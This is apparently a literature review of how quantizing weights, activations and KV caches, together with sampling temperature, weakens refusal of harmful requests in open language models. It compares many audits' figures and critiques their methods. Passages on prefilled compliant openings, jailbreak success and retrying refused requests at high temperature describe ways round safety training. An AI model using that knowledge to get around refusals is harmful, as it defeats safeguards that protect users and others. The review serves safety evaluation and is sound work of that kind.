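The conditional flip rate counts harmful requests that the original model refused and the quantized model answered. It leaves out changes in the other direction, which makes a large difference for Mistral-7B. The original model refused 328 of the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench. With a 4-bit cache, the model answered 50 of those 328, a conditional flip rate of 15.2%. But the reported rates imply that it also refused 44 requests that the original had answered, so its overall refusal rate fell only from 63.1% to 61.9%.

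| Model | Refusal rate, 16-bit cache | Refusal rate, 4-bit cache | Conditional flip, 4 bits | Conditional flip, 3 bits | Perplexity, 16 → 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.0% | 10.0% | 90.3% | 80.6% | 6.52 → 44,985 |
| Mistral-7B | 63.1% | 61.9% | 15.2% | 17.1% | 5.22 → 5.37 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 72.7% | 72.7% | 10.6% | 11.4% | 3.70 → 4.08 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 96.9% | 93.5% | 4.8% | 43.7% | 5.54 → 6.60 |
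| DeepSeek-7B | 93.8% | 91.9% | 3.7% | 51.6% | 6.86 → 7.50 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 93.1% | 94.4% | 0.8% | 1.7% | 6.43 → 7.18 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 99.0% | 98.8% | 0.2% | 0.8% | 7.73 → 7.85 |

Xu and colleagues call Mistral's case a silent collapse because its perplexity rose by a factor of only 1.03. They are right that perplexity is a poor warning of lost refusals. Llama's perplexity rose more, yet it kept almost all its refusals. But "collapse" is too strong, because Mistral still refused nearly as many requests overall as before, even though 50 requests went from refused to answered.

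In the simulation, 8-bit caches were almost harmless, and no model's overall refusal rate on AdvBench moved by more than 0.6 percentage points. A real FP8 cache did much worse. The researchers ran Qwen2.5-7B in vLLM on 100 AdvBench prompts, of which the original refused 99. The model answered 7 of those 99 (7.1%) with an E4M3 cache and 30 (30.3%) with an E5M2 cache.

Xu and colleagues' conference abstract describes the E5M2 result as roughly 150 times worse than simulated uniform 8-bit quantization. That ratio is very imprecise, because the simulated figure of 0.2% is a single request out of 515. The two tests also scaled the cache differently. vLLM's documentation page *Quantized KV Cache* describes one scale for a whole tensor, and vLLM sets every scale to 1.0 unless the operator calibrates them. Comparing the two FP8 layouts is more reliable, since both ran in the same software on the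 same prompts.

### Why mantissa bits matter for Qwen

E5M2 has one fewer mantissa bit than E4M3, so by the earlier formula its typical error is twice as large, at 5.1% of the value. It is still more accurate than INT4 for bell-shaped data. But for the largest values in a tensor, the gap between neighboring E5M2 levels is an eighth to a quarter of the value, which is about as coarse as INT4.

FP8's wide spacing between large values matters when small differences between those values carry information. Suppose one component of the attention keys varies from token to token between 101 and 107. E4M3's levels in that range are 8 apart, so every value rounds to 104 and the variation disappears. E5M2's levels are 16 apart. An 8-bit integer grid from −107 to 107 has steps of only about 0.8, so it keeps the variation.

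Some Qwen models have keys like this. Jian Zhang (2026) found in *Fast 4-bit KV-Cache Decoding on Hopper GPUs* that reasoning models built on Qwen2-family models can collapse with an E4M3 cache in vLLM, without any error message. The cause was a large constant that the first layer adds to every key. Keeping that layer's cache in BF16 restored the models and increased cache memory by 1/28 in a 28-layer model. A Llama model trained on the same reasoning data has no such constant and did not collapse.

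Subtracting the average key before rounding also helps. This shifts all of a token's attention scores by the same amount. Attention depends only on the differences between scores, so without rounding the result would be the same.

Jian Zhang's results suggest that Qwen's problem isn't specific to safety, because they are for general performance rather than refusals. The audit supports this, since Qwen2.5-7B kept almost all its refusals with a simulated 8-bit cache, but its score on the instruction-following test IFEval fell from 69.5% to 59.9%.

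The 4-bit Qwen result is harder to interpret. The model's perplexity suggests that it was barely working, and it refused 97.2% of the harmless prompts in XSTest but answered most of the harmful ones in AdvBench. Human raters counted gibberish as refusal and still found a conditional flip rate of 90.5% in their sample.

### Giving each channel its own scale

Xu and colleagues offer a more general explanation. They use "channel" to mean one component of the key or value vectors. If all channels share a scale, the channel with the widest range makes the others lose most of their detail, as an outlier does to the other weights in its group.

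They argue that refusal depends on a few directions in the model's activations, and that rounding can destroy these directions while hardly changing perplexity, which is an average over everything the model represents. They estimate that these directions are 100 to 1,000 times more vulnerable, assuming that they carry far less energy than average.

To find out whether separate scales would help, they round the cache at the most sensitive layer in two ways and compute

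per-channel reduction = 1 − (flip rate with one scale per channel / flip rate with one scale for all)

A high value means that refusals depend on ordinary channels that were losing precision because of outliers. A low value means that refusals depend on the outlier channels, so finer scales can't help much. In a third group of models, the damage builds up over many layers. The procedure takes about 35 minutes of GPU time, and the per-channel measurement usually needs only 20 prompts.

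Per-channel reduction was 100% for Gemma-2-9B and 54.5% for Qwen2.5-7B. Giving each group of 64 channels its own scale cut Gemma's conditional flip rate with a 2-bit cache from 91.8% to 2.7%, but cut Qwen's rate with a 4-bit cache only from 90.3% to 88.2%. Keeping Qwen's first two layers at 16 bits cut its rate to 1.9% and used 7% more cache memory. The first layer was the critical one, as in Jian Zhang's work.

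The measure is less reliable between these extremes. DeepSeek-7B scored 87.5%, but 2-bit KIVI, a cache format with a separate scale for each key channel, removed only 22.1% of the model's flips.

### FP8 caches in other models

Evidence from other models is mixed. In *Why Gated DeltaNet Survives 4-Bit Quantization*, Kozyrev and Maiboroda (2026) studied a model with 27 billion weights in which only 16 of 64 layers have a KV cache. An FP8 cache with scales of 1.0 changed no task score by more than the variation between random seeds, but it raised perplexity on 32,000-token inputs by 0.13 for the original model and 0.41 for a 4-bit version. Calibrated scales reduced the 4-bit version's increase to 0.07.

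*SplitZip* (2026) reports lower accuracy with an E4M3 cache in all five of its tests. On a set of hard programming problems, Qwen3-32B fell from 50.0% to 35.7%. Scores on the other four tests, which used long documents, fell by 1.5 to 4.7 points. These results are consistent with test sets of only 133 and 64 questions, where such drops would amount to two or three answers. The paper also proposes a lossless alternative to FP8, and emphasising these losses would strengthen the case for it.

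Other studies treat an FP8 cache as the baseline. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) found that a build with NVFP4 weights and an FP8 cache retained a median of 99.52% of the reference model's accuracy on 35 benchmarks. The reference also had an FP8 cache, so the comparison can't measure how the cache affects accuracy.

### Rounding the activations

FP8 serving usually rounds activations as well as weights. *Activation Approximations Can Incur Safety Vulnerabilities Even in Aligned LLMs* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) isolated the effect of changing the activations by leaving the weights of Llama-3.1-8B at 16 bits. It tested two integer methods, SmoothQuant and OmniQuant, as well as setting the smallest activations to zero, and measured attack success on AdvBench.

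| Activations | Attack success | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 0.2% | 8.05 |
| 8 bits, SmoothQuant | 41.9% | 9.56 |
| 8 bits, OmniQuant | 33.5% | 9.85 |
| 4 bits, SmoothQuant | 55.2% | 10.35 |
| 4 bits, OmniQuant | 47.1% | 10.79 |
| Smallest 25% set to zero | 28.9% | 8.09 |

The 8-bit figures probably don't represent ordinary 8-bit serving, because the error in these "8-bit" builds must have been unusually large. Going from 8 to 4 bits should make a typical integer error about 18 times larger, but the errors measured here rose by only about a quarter to a third. Perplexity also rose by 19–22% at 8 bits, although Kurtić and colleagues found only small benchmark losses when they rounded both weights and activations of the same model to INT8.

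The result for zeroed activations is more convincing evidence that small errors can weaken refusals, since perplexity hardly changed. Zhang and colleagues also added random noise to the activations of ten models, and attack success rose in all of them. In Llama-2-7B it rose from 1.3% to 56.7%, while perplexity rose only from 7.84 to 7.91. These results are worst cases, because the researchers searched for the noise level that made attacks most successful. With more noise than that, the models wrote gibberish and attack success fell.

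Errors in the first few layers did the most damage. Harmful prompts normally formed a distinct cluster in the first layer's activations, but the errors made them overlap with harmless ones. The paper's remedy, QuadA, adds similar errors during safety training so that the model learns to refuse despite them.

These experiments show that keeping a model's weights at 16 bits doesn't guarantee safety if the software rounds other values. None of them used FP8 activations, so they aren't evidence that FP8 serving weakens refusals.

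### What the FP8 label leaves out

An "FP8 model" may have FP8 weights, activations, cache or all three. *The State of FP8 KV-Cache and Attention Quantization in vLLM* (Kübler, Kurtić and colleagues) reports that vLLM's FP8 cache setting also runs the attention calculation in FP8. Operators can use either the E5M2 or the E4M3 layout for the cache. E5M2 covers a wider range and needs a scale less, but based on the Qwen evidence, E4M3 is the safer choice for refusals, preferably with calibrated scales. vLLM also lets operators leave sensitive layers unquantized.

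So which part of the model is rounded, and how many mantissa bits the format has, can matter as much as the nominal bit-width. A 4-bit version of a model with a 16-bit cache could refuse harmful requests more reliably than an FP8 version with an E5M2 cache. A fair comparison of INT4 and FP8 weights therefore has to use the same cache format for both.

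## Do 4-bit and 3-bit models refuse fewer harmful requests?

Most 4-bit models refuse about as many harmful requests as their originals. Some are clearly less safe, and in one small model the attack success rate nearly doubled. There are too few measurements of 3-bit models to give a typical figure.

### Nine models at 16, 8 and 4 bits

*The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment* (Prasad and Pal, 2026) is one of the largest audits and has the most reassuring results. Prasad and Pal tested nine chat models from six families at FP16, INT8 and INT4, using six sampling temperatures, which control how random the replies are. A panel of six language models judged the roughly 322,000 responses, about 2,000 for each combination of model, precision and temperature.

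INT4 lowered the attack success rate or left it unchanged in seven of the nine models. The clearest exception was SmolLM3-3B, which was the easiest to attack before quantization. Its attack success rate rose from 18.5% to 36.0%. Prasad and Pal conclude that standard INT8 and INT4 quantization is reasonable for models with strong safety training.

That conclusion covers only GPTQ at INT8 and AWQ at INT4. In Kaya's 4-bit builds, AWQ did less damage than plain rounding. A lower attack success rate can also come from over-refusal or gibberish rather than better recognition of harm.

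The result agrees with an early audit by Hong, Duan and colleagues (2024), *Decoding Compressed Trust*. According to *Silent Alarm* (2026), the audit found that moderate 4-bit quantization sometimes preserved or improved a model's trustworthiness, compared with coarser compression. Trustworthiness is a broader measure than refusal, but Belkhiter and colleagues (2024) also reported that quantized copies of Vicuna-13B, an older chat model, resisted complex jailbreaks better than the original.

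Later audits found more losses. *Q-resafe* (2025) reports that safety fell further at lower bit-widths. *The Privacy and Security Risks of Edge LLM Optimization* tested models small enough for phones and laptops, and concluded that compression after training "systematically degrades guardrails". Its NF4 build of Mistral-7B changed 18% of its decisions and lost 9% of its safety refusals. Many of the changed decisions were therefore not lost refusals.

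### Temperature and rounding

Prasad and Pal found that temperature was a larger risk than rounding. To apply a temperature *T*, the software divides every candidate's score by *T* before it turns the scores into probabilities. Near 0, the model always picks the top candidate. At 1, it picks at random according to its own probabilities. If refusing leads complying by a margin *m*, then

P(comply) = 1 / (1 + e^(m/T))

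With a margin of 2, the model complies 1.8% of the time at a temperature of 0.5 and 11.9% of the time at 1. Rounding noise with a standard deviation of 1 would have a 2.3% chance of flipping the same decision, by the formula in the earlier section on flips. These figures treat refusal as a single choice. Real replies contain many tokens, though the first few largely determine whether the model refuses.

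Repeated attempts widen the difference. A build running at temperature 0 normally gives the same answer every time, so resending a refused request doesn't help. At temperature 1, the build samples a new reply on each attempt, and a user who sends the request described above ten times has a 72% chance of getting at least one compliant reply.

An average attack success rate can miss this instability. A model with a 20% rate may always comply with the same fifth of harmful requests, or it may comply with each request one time in five. In the second case, a user who keeps retrying can eventually get an answer to almost any request. Prasad and Pal's measure of unstable decisions reached 53.0% at temperature 1, even where the average attack success rate changed only modestly.

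Two other studies found similar instability. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, ran four models on 876 harmful prompts, each with 20 combinations of temperature and random seed. The models refused in some runs and complied in others on 18–28% of the prompts. Kaya compared sampling with quantization on harmful requests where the opening of the reply was prefilled. Rerunning two of the original models at temperature 0 changed no replies. Depending on the model, 8-bit builds changed 3.0–10.1% of the judge's verdicts, and 4-bit builds changed 8.0–18.5%. Sampling changed more verdicts than either.

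The effect of temperature varies between models, however. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) found that raising the temperature from 0 to 0.7 always made Llama-based models more harmful on average but had no discernible effect on Mistral-based ones. *Stochastic Monkeys at Play* (2024) even found the opposite ranking of risks. Using 4-bit weights tended to reduce safety, by 10.5% in Llama 3, while sampling rarely did. Its attacks already added variation by randomly editing the prompts, so sampling may have had less effect.

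Prasad and Pal also tested whether quantization and temperature do more harm together than the sum of their separate effects. On their index, a negative value means the combination did less harm than that sum. The values ranged from −0.195 to +0.045, so the two risks mostly did not compound.

The formula above suggests one reason. Suppose refusing leads by 0.5, and rounding shifts the scores by 1 in favour of complying.

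| | Before rounding | After rounding |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of complying at temperature 0 | 0% | 100% |
| Chance of complying at temperature 1 | 38% | 62% |

Rounding error changes the outcome completely at temperature 0 but adds only 24 points at temperature 1, because the outcome there was already uncertain.

### No 4-bit method is safest for every model

Prasad and Pal's INT4 results come from a single method, so they can't show how much the method matters. Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability of Large Language Models*, compared AWQ with three other methods:

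- QUIK rounds to evenly spaced levels but keeps some important parts of the model unrounded.
- AQLM and QuIP# use vector quantization, which rounds several weights together by matching them to stored patterns.

The researchers wanted questions hard enough to show differences between the builds. For each question in an existing set, XSafety, they asked GPT-4o ten times to score out of 100 how likely a model would be to decline it. They discarded questions that averaged below 50, then removed unclear ones by hand. They named the remaining 1,067 questions OpenSafetyMini. The table shows the share of safe replies to these questions, as judged by another language model, Gemma 2 27B.

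| Build | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit original | 93.1% | 84.8% |
| AWQ, 4 bits | 89.5% | 83.1% |
| QUIK, 4 bits | 93.3% | 76.4% |
| QuIP#, 4 bits | 84.4% | 79.5% |
| AQLM, 2 bits | 89.0% | 77.9% |
| QuIP#, 2 bits | 84.3% | 70.1% |

QUIK was the safest 4-bit method for Llama and the least safe for Mistral. This reversal is too large to be chance, since Mistral lost 8.4 points with QUIK, and the difference between two builds has a standard error of roughly 1 to 2 points with 1,067 questions. AWQ's loss of 3.6 points in Llama is also probably real, but its loss of 1.7 points in Mistral may be chance. In a larger version of the audit, with 66 quantized variants, no method was consistently safest either, according to Kaya.

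Bit-width alone predicts these results poorly. Llama was safer with 2-bit AQLM than with 4-bit QuIP#, and QuIP# did almost equally badly at 2 and 4 bits. Kharinaev and colleagues ran only AQLM and QuIP# at 2 bits, so their results show that AQLM did better than QuIP#, but don't support their broader claim that vector quantization gives the best safety at 2 bits.

How safe a quantized model appears also depends on the test questions. An audit that used only the original XSafety set would have found almost no effect from AWQ, which lowered Llama's share of safe replies on that set by only 0.6 points.

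### Unsafe replies and broken replies

To check the judge's work, five people with linguistics degrees each labelled 4,268 replies from four versions of Llama-3.1-8B: the original, 4-bit QUIK, 2-bit QuIP# and an "abliterated" copy, altered to remove its tendency to refuse. The judge agreed with the human labels 92% of the time.

| Llama-3.1-8B | Safe | Unsafe | Ambiguous | Gibberish or repetition |
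|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit original | 90.6% | 7.4% | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| QUIK, 4 bits | 90.8% | 7.8% | 0.9% | 0.5% |
| QuIP#, 2 bits | 78.8% | 13.5% | 1.4% | 6.3% |
| Abliterated, 16 bits | 58.7% | 37.0% | 2.8% | 1.5% |

The 2-bit build's share of safe replies fell by 11.8 percentage points, but nearly half of that drop came from gibberish or repetition. Its share of unsafe replies rose by 6.1 points, compared with 29.7 points for the abliterated copy, so even this badly damaged build kept most of its safety training.

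Counting broken replies as failures to refuse exaggerates the danger, while measuring only the attack success rate can make a model too broken to be useful look perfectly safe.

That second problem appears in *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026), which also compares FP8 with 4-bit methods. It tested Gemma-7B on the English prompts of MultiJail, a set of harmful requests. LLM.int8() is an 8-bit integer method, and SmoothQuant rounds both weights and activations.

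| Gemma-7B | Safe | Unsafe | Invalid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 92.9% | 6.9% | 0.2% |
| FP8 | 92.4% | 7.3% | 0.1% |
| LLM.int8() | 93.1% | 6.8% | 0.0% |
| AWQ | 93.7% | 6.2% | 0.1% |
| GPTQ | 93.4% | 6.1% | 0.2% |
| SmoothQuant | 0.0% | 0.0% | 99.8% |

SmoothQuant broke the model so badly that it gave no unsafe replies. The other builds were all about as safe as the original. FP8 had the lowest share of safe replies among them, but its 1.3-point gap with AWQ is smaller than FP8's standard deviation of 2.2. This test therefore gives no reason to prefer FP8 to a 4-bit build of this model for safety.

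### Compliant openings and the chat format

A chat model reads a conversation as one continuous text, with markers that show where each speaker's turn begins and ends. In *Quantization Breaks the Format*, Park, Kim and Lee (2026) prefilled the model's turn in GGUF builds with an opening that agreed to the request. Kaya reports that most of the failures at 2 bits were in the smallest models.

The way a reply begins can change the result of an audit. When Kaya tested three small models, a 4-bit Qwen build became more likely to continue a harmful reply that the test had started, while a 4-bit Llama build became less likely to comply with ordinary jailbreaks. An audit that used only one of these tests would have missed one of these changes.

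### How little is known about 3-bit models

Kharinaev et al. list six earlier audits of quantized models. The three that included 3-bit weights (Li et al., Liu et al. and Jin et al.) all used multiple-choice questions, which don't measure whether a model refuses to help.

The abliterated Llama scored 73.9% on SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test of safety knowledge, the same as the original. But it gave five times as many unsafe replies when it had to write its own answers. A 3-bit model could likewise stop refusing harmful requests and still do well on a multiple-choice test.

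The few direct measurements at around 3 bits come mainly from GGUF k-quants. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) covers seven GGUF levels as well as AWQ and GPTQ builds. Kaya reports that refusal changed by up to 57 points in a group that includes the AWQ, GPTQ and 2- and 3-bit GGUF builds, but by no more than 3 points in any Q4_K_M build. The 57-point figure is the maximum for the whole group, so it doesn't give the loss at 3 bits.

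The Banterhearts project, which publishes its own technical reports, has also tested GGUF builds. *Conclusive Report 138-143* combines 306,996 samples from several of the project's studies and describes quantization below Q3_K_S as "catastrophic" for safety. This threshold implies that the worst damage begins at around 2 bits, just below Q3_K_S. One of the combined studies, *Technical Report 140*, tested jailbreaks on four models in six formats, including Q3_K_M and Q2_K. The project tested only models with up to 14.8 billion weights, always at temperature 0.

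Banterhearts' *Technical Report 134 v3* (2026) has nearly the same design as Kadadekar's study, with six models from four families and the same mix of GGUF, AWQ and GPTQ builds. The two probably share data, so they shouldn't count as separate confirmations.

Xu and colleagues measured refusals with 3-bit integers, but they rounded the KV cache and left the weights at 16 bits. The bit-width at which refusals began to collapse differed by four bits between model families. If the effect of 3-bit weights varies as much, an average over several models would be a poor predictor of any one model's refusals.

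None of these audits directly measured refusals in models with plain INT3 weights, the kind that GPTQ or AWQ produces. Llama lost only 4.0 points with 2-bit AQLM, so an equally careful 3-bit quantization would probably lose less. Round-to-nearest could do much worse, since it is also the method that damages general ability most at 3 bits.

A good safety result at 4 bits is weak evidence that the 3-bit version will be safe, because the extra rounding error mostly reverses decisions that were fairly secure at 4 bits.

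### The audits side by side

The table covers audits that rounded the weights and tested written replies.

| Audit | Models | Methods and bits | Prompts and scoring | Change from the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prasad and Pal | 9 models from 6 families | GPTQ at 8 bits, AWQ at 4 | About 322,000 responses at 6 temperatures; panel of 6 models | At 4 bits, attack success unchanged or lower in 7 of 9; up 17.5 points in SmolLM3-3B |
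| Kharinaev and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B | AWQ and QUIK at 4 bits, QuIP# at 4 and 2, AQLM at 2 | 1,067 questions; Gemma 2 27B, with human checks | Safe replies between 8.6 points lower and 0.2 higher at 4 bits; 4.0 to 14.7 points lower at 2 bits |
| *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* | Gemma-7B, Llama-3.1-8B | FP8, 8-bit integer methods, AWQ, GPTQ | English MultiJail; safe, unsafe or invalid | No clear change, except that SmoothQuant broke Gemma |
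| Kaya | Three models with 3–4 billion weights | Several 4-bit methods, with 8-bit builds for comparison | 562 prefilled requests and 400 jailbreaks; Qwen2.5-14B, with some human labels | Less safe in one model, less compliant in another, no clear change in the third |
| Kadadekar | 6 models from 4 families | 7 GGUF levels; AWQ and GPTQ at 4 bits | 51 combinations of model and format | Refusal changed by up to 57 points, but by at most 3 with Q4_K_M |

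The results conflict less when the model and method are the same. Two of these audits tested Llama-3.1-8B with AWQ. Its share of safe replies fell by 0.6 points on XSafety, 3.6 on OpenSafetyMini and 2.6 on MultiJail. On MultiJail, nearly half of the fall came from invalid replies, and the whole change was within the normal variation between runs. AWQ therefore seems to reduce this model's share of safe replies by a few points at most.

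The AWQ results conflict more across the whole table. Prasad and Pal found AWQ harmless in most of their models, while Kadadekar includes AWQ in the group of builds with large changes. Differences between models could explain part of the conflict, as could faulty builds like Kaya's failed GPTQ copy of Qwen2.5-3B.

SmolLM3's large loss suggests that models with weak safety training are more vulnerable to rounding. Kharinaev and colleagues describe Mistral-7B as unaligned, but their results support this pattern only at 2 bits, where Mistral lost more than Llama with both AQLM (6.9 points against 4.0) and QuIP# (14.7 against 8.8). At 4 bits, the worst losses were almost equal, at 8.4 points for Mistral and 8.6 for Llama. Strong safety training therefore gives some protection, but a poorly matched 4-bit method can still make a well-trained model less safe.

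## Is safety lost sooner than general ability?

Losses of safety and ability are hard to compare because the same amount of damage can lower a model's refusal rate and its accuracy by different amounts. Suppose quantization flips a random tenth of a model's decisions. If the model refused 95% of harmful requests, it loses 9.5 points of refusals and gains 0.5, so its refusal rate falls by 9 points. If it answered 60% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly, it loses 6 points of right answers and gains 4, so its accuracy falls by 2 points. The refusal rate falls more than four times as far as accuracy, even though quantization flipped the same share of decisions in both cases.

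Two tests are fairer. The first compares how many builds lose safety but keep their ability with how many lose ability but stay safe. If safety is more fragile, the first group should be much larger. The second test checks whether the builds that lose the most ability also lose the most safety.

### Builds that write well but refuse less

*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* has the most data for the first test. In it, Kadadekar tested each of 51 builds (combinations of model and format) on 735 quality prompts, ranging from summaries to code, and 468 safety prompts. The quality score used below, BERTScore, compares a reply's meaning with that of a reference answer. Kadadekar calls a build a "hidden danger" if its quality falls by no more than 2 points while its refusal rate falls by at least 10. Nine builds meet this definition.

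| Model | Format | Change in BERTScore (points) | Change in refusal rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | GPTQ | +8.5 | −68.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | AWQ | +8.3 | −61.8 |
| Phi-2 | GPTQ | +3.2 | −55.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | AWQ | −0.8 | −22.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | GPTQ | 0.0 | −20.9 |
| Mistral-7B | AWQ | −1.5 | −15.9 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Q3_K_S | +1.0 | −13.6 |
| Mistral-7B | GPTQ | −0.3 | −12.3 |
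| Qwen2.5-7B | Q2_K | +2.4 | −12.3 |

Seven of the nine are AWQ or GPTQ builds, and the study included only 11 such builds. The other four AWQ and GPTQ builds are of Qwen models. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, quality and refusals collapsed together. The two builds of Qwen2.5-7B seem to have passed, since the study rejected only nine of the 11 AWQ and GPTQ builds.

The k-quants did much better. When a language model judged the replies, refusal rates changed by at most 2.7 points for builds from Q8_0 down to Q4_K_M, by up to 8.2 points for Q3_K_S, and by up to 16.4 points for Q2_K.

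Rounding may not be the only cause of the large AWQ and GPTQ losses. Kadadekar ran the GGUF files in llama.cpp and the AWQ and GPTQ builds in two other programs, and the 16-bit baselines seem to belong to the GGUF series. A difference between the programs, such as in how they format a chat, could change refusals even without rounding. This is more likely given that BERTScore, a measure of quality, rose by more than 8 points in both 4-bit builds of Llama-3.2-1B. Rounding error shouldn't improve a model's writing, and two methods that round differently shouldn't improve it by the same amount.

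Tests of other 4-bit copies of Llama-3.2-1B found much smaller losses. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models*, gave an NF4 copy 520 harmful requests and found that it failed to refuse only 0.4 percentage points more often than the original. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Trustworthiness of SLMs*, tested AWQ and GPTQ copies on ethics, privacy, robustness and fairness. The average score fell by 0.4 points for AWQ and 2.4 points for GPTQ. This second study didn't measure refusal, so it can't rule out a loss of refusals, but a 60-point loss is hard to accept until someone reproduces it with the original and the copy running in the same software.

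The size of the losses also depends on how the study scores refusal. It uses a keyword search and a judge, and their results differ by 65 points for the Q4_K_M build of Mistral-7B. The losses in the table probably come from the keyword search, because for three of the four formats, the table includes a loss larger than any in the judge's scores. For GPTQ, the largest loss in the table is 68.2 points, but the judge's scores change by at most 51.4. The Q3_K_S build of Llama-3.2-1B lost 13.6 points in the table but at most 8.2 by the judge's scores, so it would not count as a hidden danger by that measure.

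A second judge, Claude Sonnet 4, agreed with the first on 89.9% of 11,470 replies, and Kadadekar reports that none of the nine builds changed category. But no human checked the labels, and one researcher ran the study alone. The models had no more than about 7 billion weights, so the results are weak evidence about larger ones.

Even at face value, these results complete only half of the first test, because the study doesn't count builds that lost quality but kept refusing. BERTScore is also a lenient measure of ability, because a reply with one wrong number can be very close in meaning to the correct one. The smaller losses, in Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B, are still good evidence that refusals can fall by 10 to 20 points without an obvious decline in the writing.

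### Does lost quality predict lost refusals?

For the second test, Kadadekar correlated each model's quality scores with its safety scores across formats. In all 36 pairings of a quality measure with a safety measure, the correlation was positive for some models and negative for others. For BERTScore and refusal, it was positive in three models and negative in three.

This supports the claim that text quality predicts refusal poorly, but it doesn't show that the relationship really reverses between models. If quality and safety were unrelated, each model's correlation would be equally likely to be positive or negative. All six would have the same sign only one time in 32, so nearly every pairing would have mixed signs. Most of the k-quants also barely changed, which leaves little variation to correlate.

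A more sensitive measure of damage doesn't predict safety well either. Rounding did almost the same damage to Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen3-4B by Kaya's likelihood measure, but only Qwen2.5-3B became clearly less safe. Llama-3.2-3B's likelihood fell much less, and it complied with jailbreaks less often than before rounding. Perplexity was also a poor predictor of the refusals that Mistral-7B lost in the KV-cache tests described earlier.

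### Medical knowledge and medical refusals

In *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks*, Twagirayezu and Mitra (2026) tested five models with 7 to 8 billion weights, three of them adapted to medicine. They compared the 16-bit originals with versions quantized with GPTQ to 8 and 4 bits, using two multiple-choice exams, MedQA and MedMCQA, and two other benchmarks. HealthBench scores written advice against criteria from physicians. MedSafetyBench measures the share of 450 harmful medical requests that a model refuses.

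The paper reports changes as percentages of the original score, which makes some small losses look large. The table converts the main 4-bit results to points.

| Model | Test | 16 bits | 4 bits | Change (points) | Change as reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | HealthBench | 49.4 | 38.0 | −11.4 | −23.0% |
| BioMistral-7B | MedMCQA | 21.3 | 17.1 | −4.2 | −19.7% |
| Meditron-7B | MedMCQA | 59.0 | 59.0 | 0.0 | 0.0% |
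| Meditron-7B | MedSafetyBench | 10.2 | 7.3 | −2.9 | −28.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MedMCQA | 29.7 | 29.2 | −0.5 | −1.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | HealthBench | 23.6 | 22.9 | −0.7 | −3.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MedSafetyBench | 37.3 | 30.7 | −6.7 | −17.8% |

Meditron had the largest reported percentage loss in safety (−28.3%), refusing 46 of the 450 requests at 16 bits and 33 at 4 bits. Qwen2.5-7B had a larger drop in the number of refusals, from 168 to 138.

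Qwen is the better example of safety falling while ability stays nearly the same. Its scores on the two exams fell by less than a point, and its score on a third test, on judging whether medical answers are correct, did not change. The loss of 30 refusals is about twice its standard error, even if we treat the two runs as independent samples. That is moderately strong evidence, though weaker than if Qwen had been the only model tested. A keyword search counted the refusals, so it may have missed some of the 30 because they were worded unusually.

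Llama-3.1-8B did the opposite, losing 11.4 points on HealthBench while its refusal rate rose by 5.6% of its original value. Both results are doubtful. Each model graded its own HealthBench answers, so the 4-bit Llama may have graded more harshly, and Twagirayezu and Mitra suspect that the keyword search produced the rise in refusals. Self-grading gave Med42-8B, a medical model, a 9.3% gain at 4 bits, which they also discount.

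Some of the exam scores don't measure ability well. MedMCQA questions have four options, so guessing would score about 25%, but Llama and BioMistral scored below that at 16 bits. Meditron scored exactly 50.0% at all three precisions on the test of correct answers, as a model would if it always gave the same verdict, so its unchanged accuracy doesn't show that it is robust to quantization.

In models quantized to 8-bit integers rather than FP8, multiple-choice scores fell by at most 1.9% of their original value, and Meditron refused one fewer request. Neither ability nor safety was clearly lost first.

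Twagirayezu and Mitra tried two ways of recovering the accuracy lost at 4 bits. They either calibrated GPTQ on MedQA questions instead of Wikipedia text, or trained small extra matrices on top of the quantized weights (QLoRA) with 1,000 MedQA examples. Both methods usually raised MedMCQA scores and lowered MedQA scores. With MedQA calibration, for example, Med42-8B rose from 26.0% to 56.1% on MedMCQA but fell from 56.9% to 26.6% on MedQA. Calibrating on 128 questions is unlikely to have added or removed that much medical knowledge, so the changes probably come from how the model formats or selects its answers. Twagirayezu and Mitra did not rerun the safety test, so we don't know whether recovering accuracy would also have restored any refusals.

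### Four kinds of request to Qwen3-4B

*Jagged Robustness* (Agnihotri, Xu and Vath, 2026) compared ability and safety in three quantized versions of Qwen3-4B. A language model judged written replies for both, with 300 replies for each test and build. The AWQ and "INT4" builds both have 4-bit weights, but the INT4 build used plain rounding in groups of 128. The last two rows show unwanted behaviour, so higher numbers are worse.

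| Test | BF16 | INT8 | AWQ | INT4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exam knowledge (MMLU) | 71.6% | 71.9% | 70.5% | 67.3% |
| Explicit instructions followed (InFoBench) | 83.3% | 80.3% | 77.7% | 82.3% |
| Everyday requests met (WildChat) | 66.0% | 62.7% | 62.3% | 57.7% |
| Compliance with deceptive requests (DeceptionBench) | 42.7% | 47.0% | 45.3% | 53.7% |
| Compliance with unsafe requests (SORRY-Bench) | 14.7% | 13.3% | 11.0% | 19.0% |

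Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that safeguards are particularly vulnerable. The INT4 results only partly support this. Compliance with deceptive requests rose by 11.0 points, the largest change, but success on everyday requests fell by 8.3. Compliance with unsafe requests rose by 4.3 points, about as much as the MMLU score fell (4.4).

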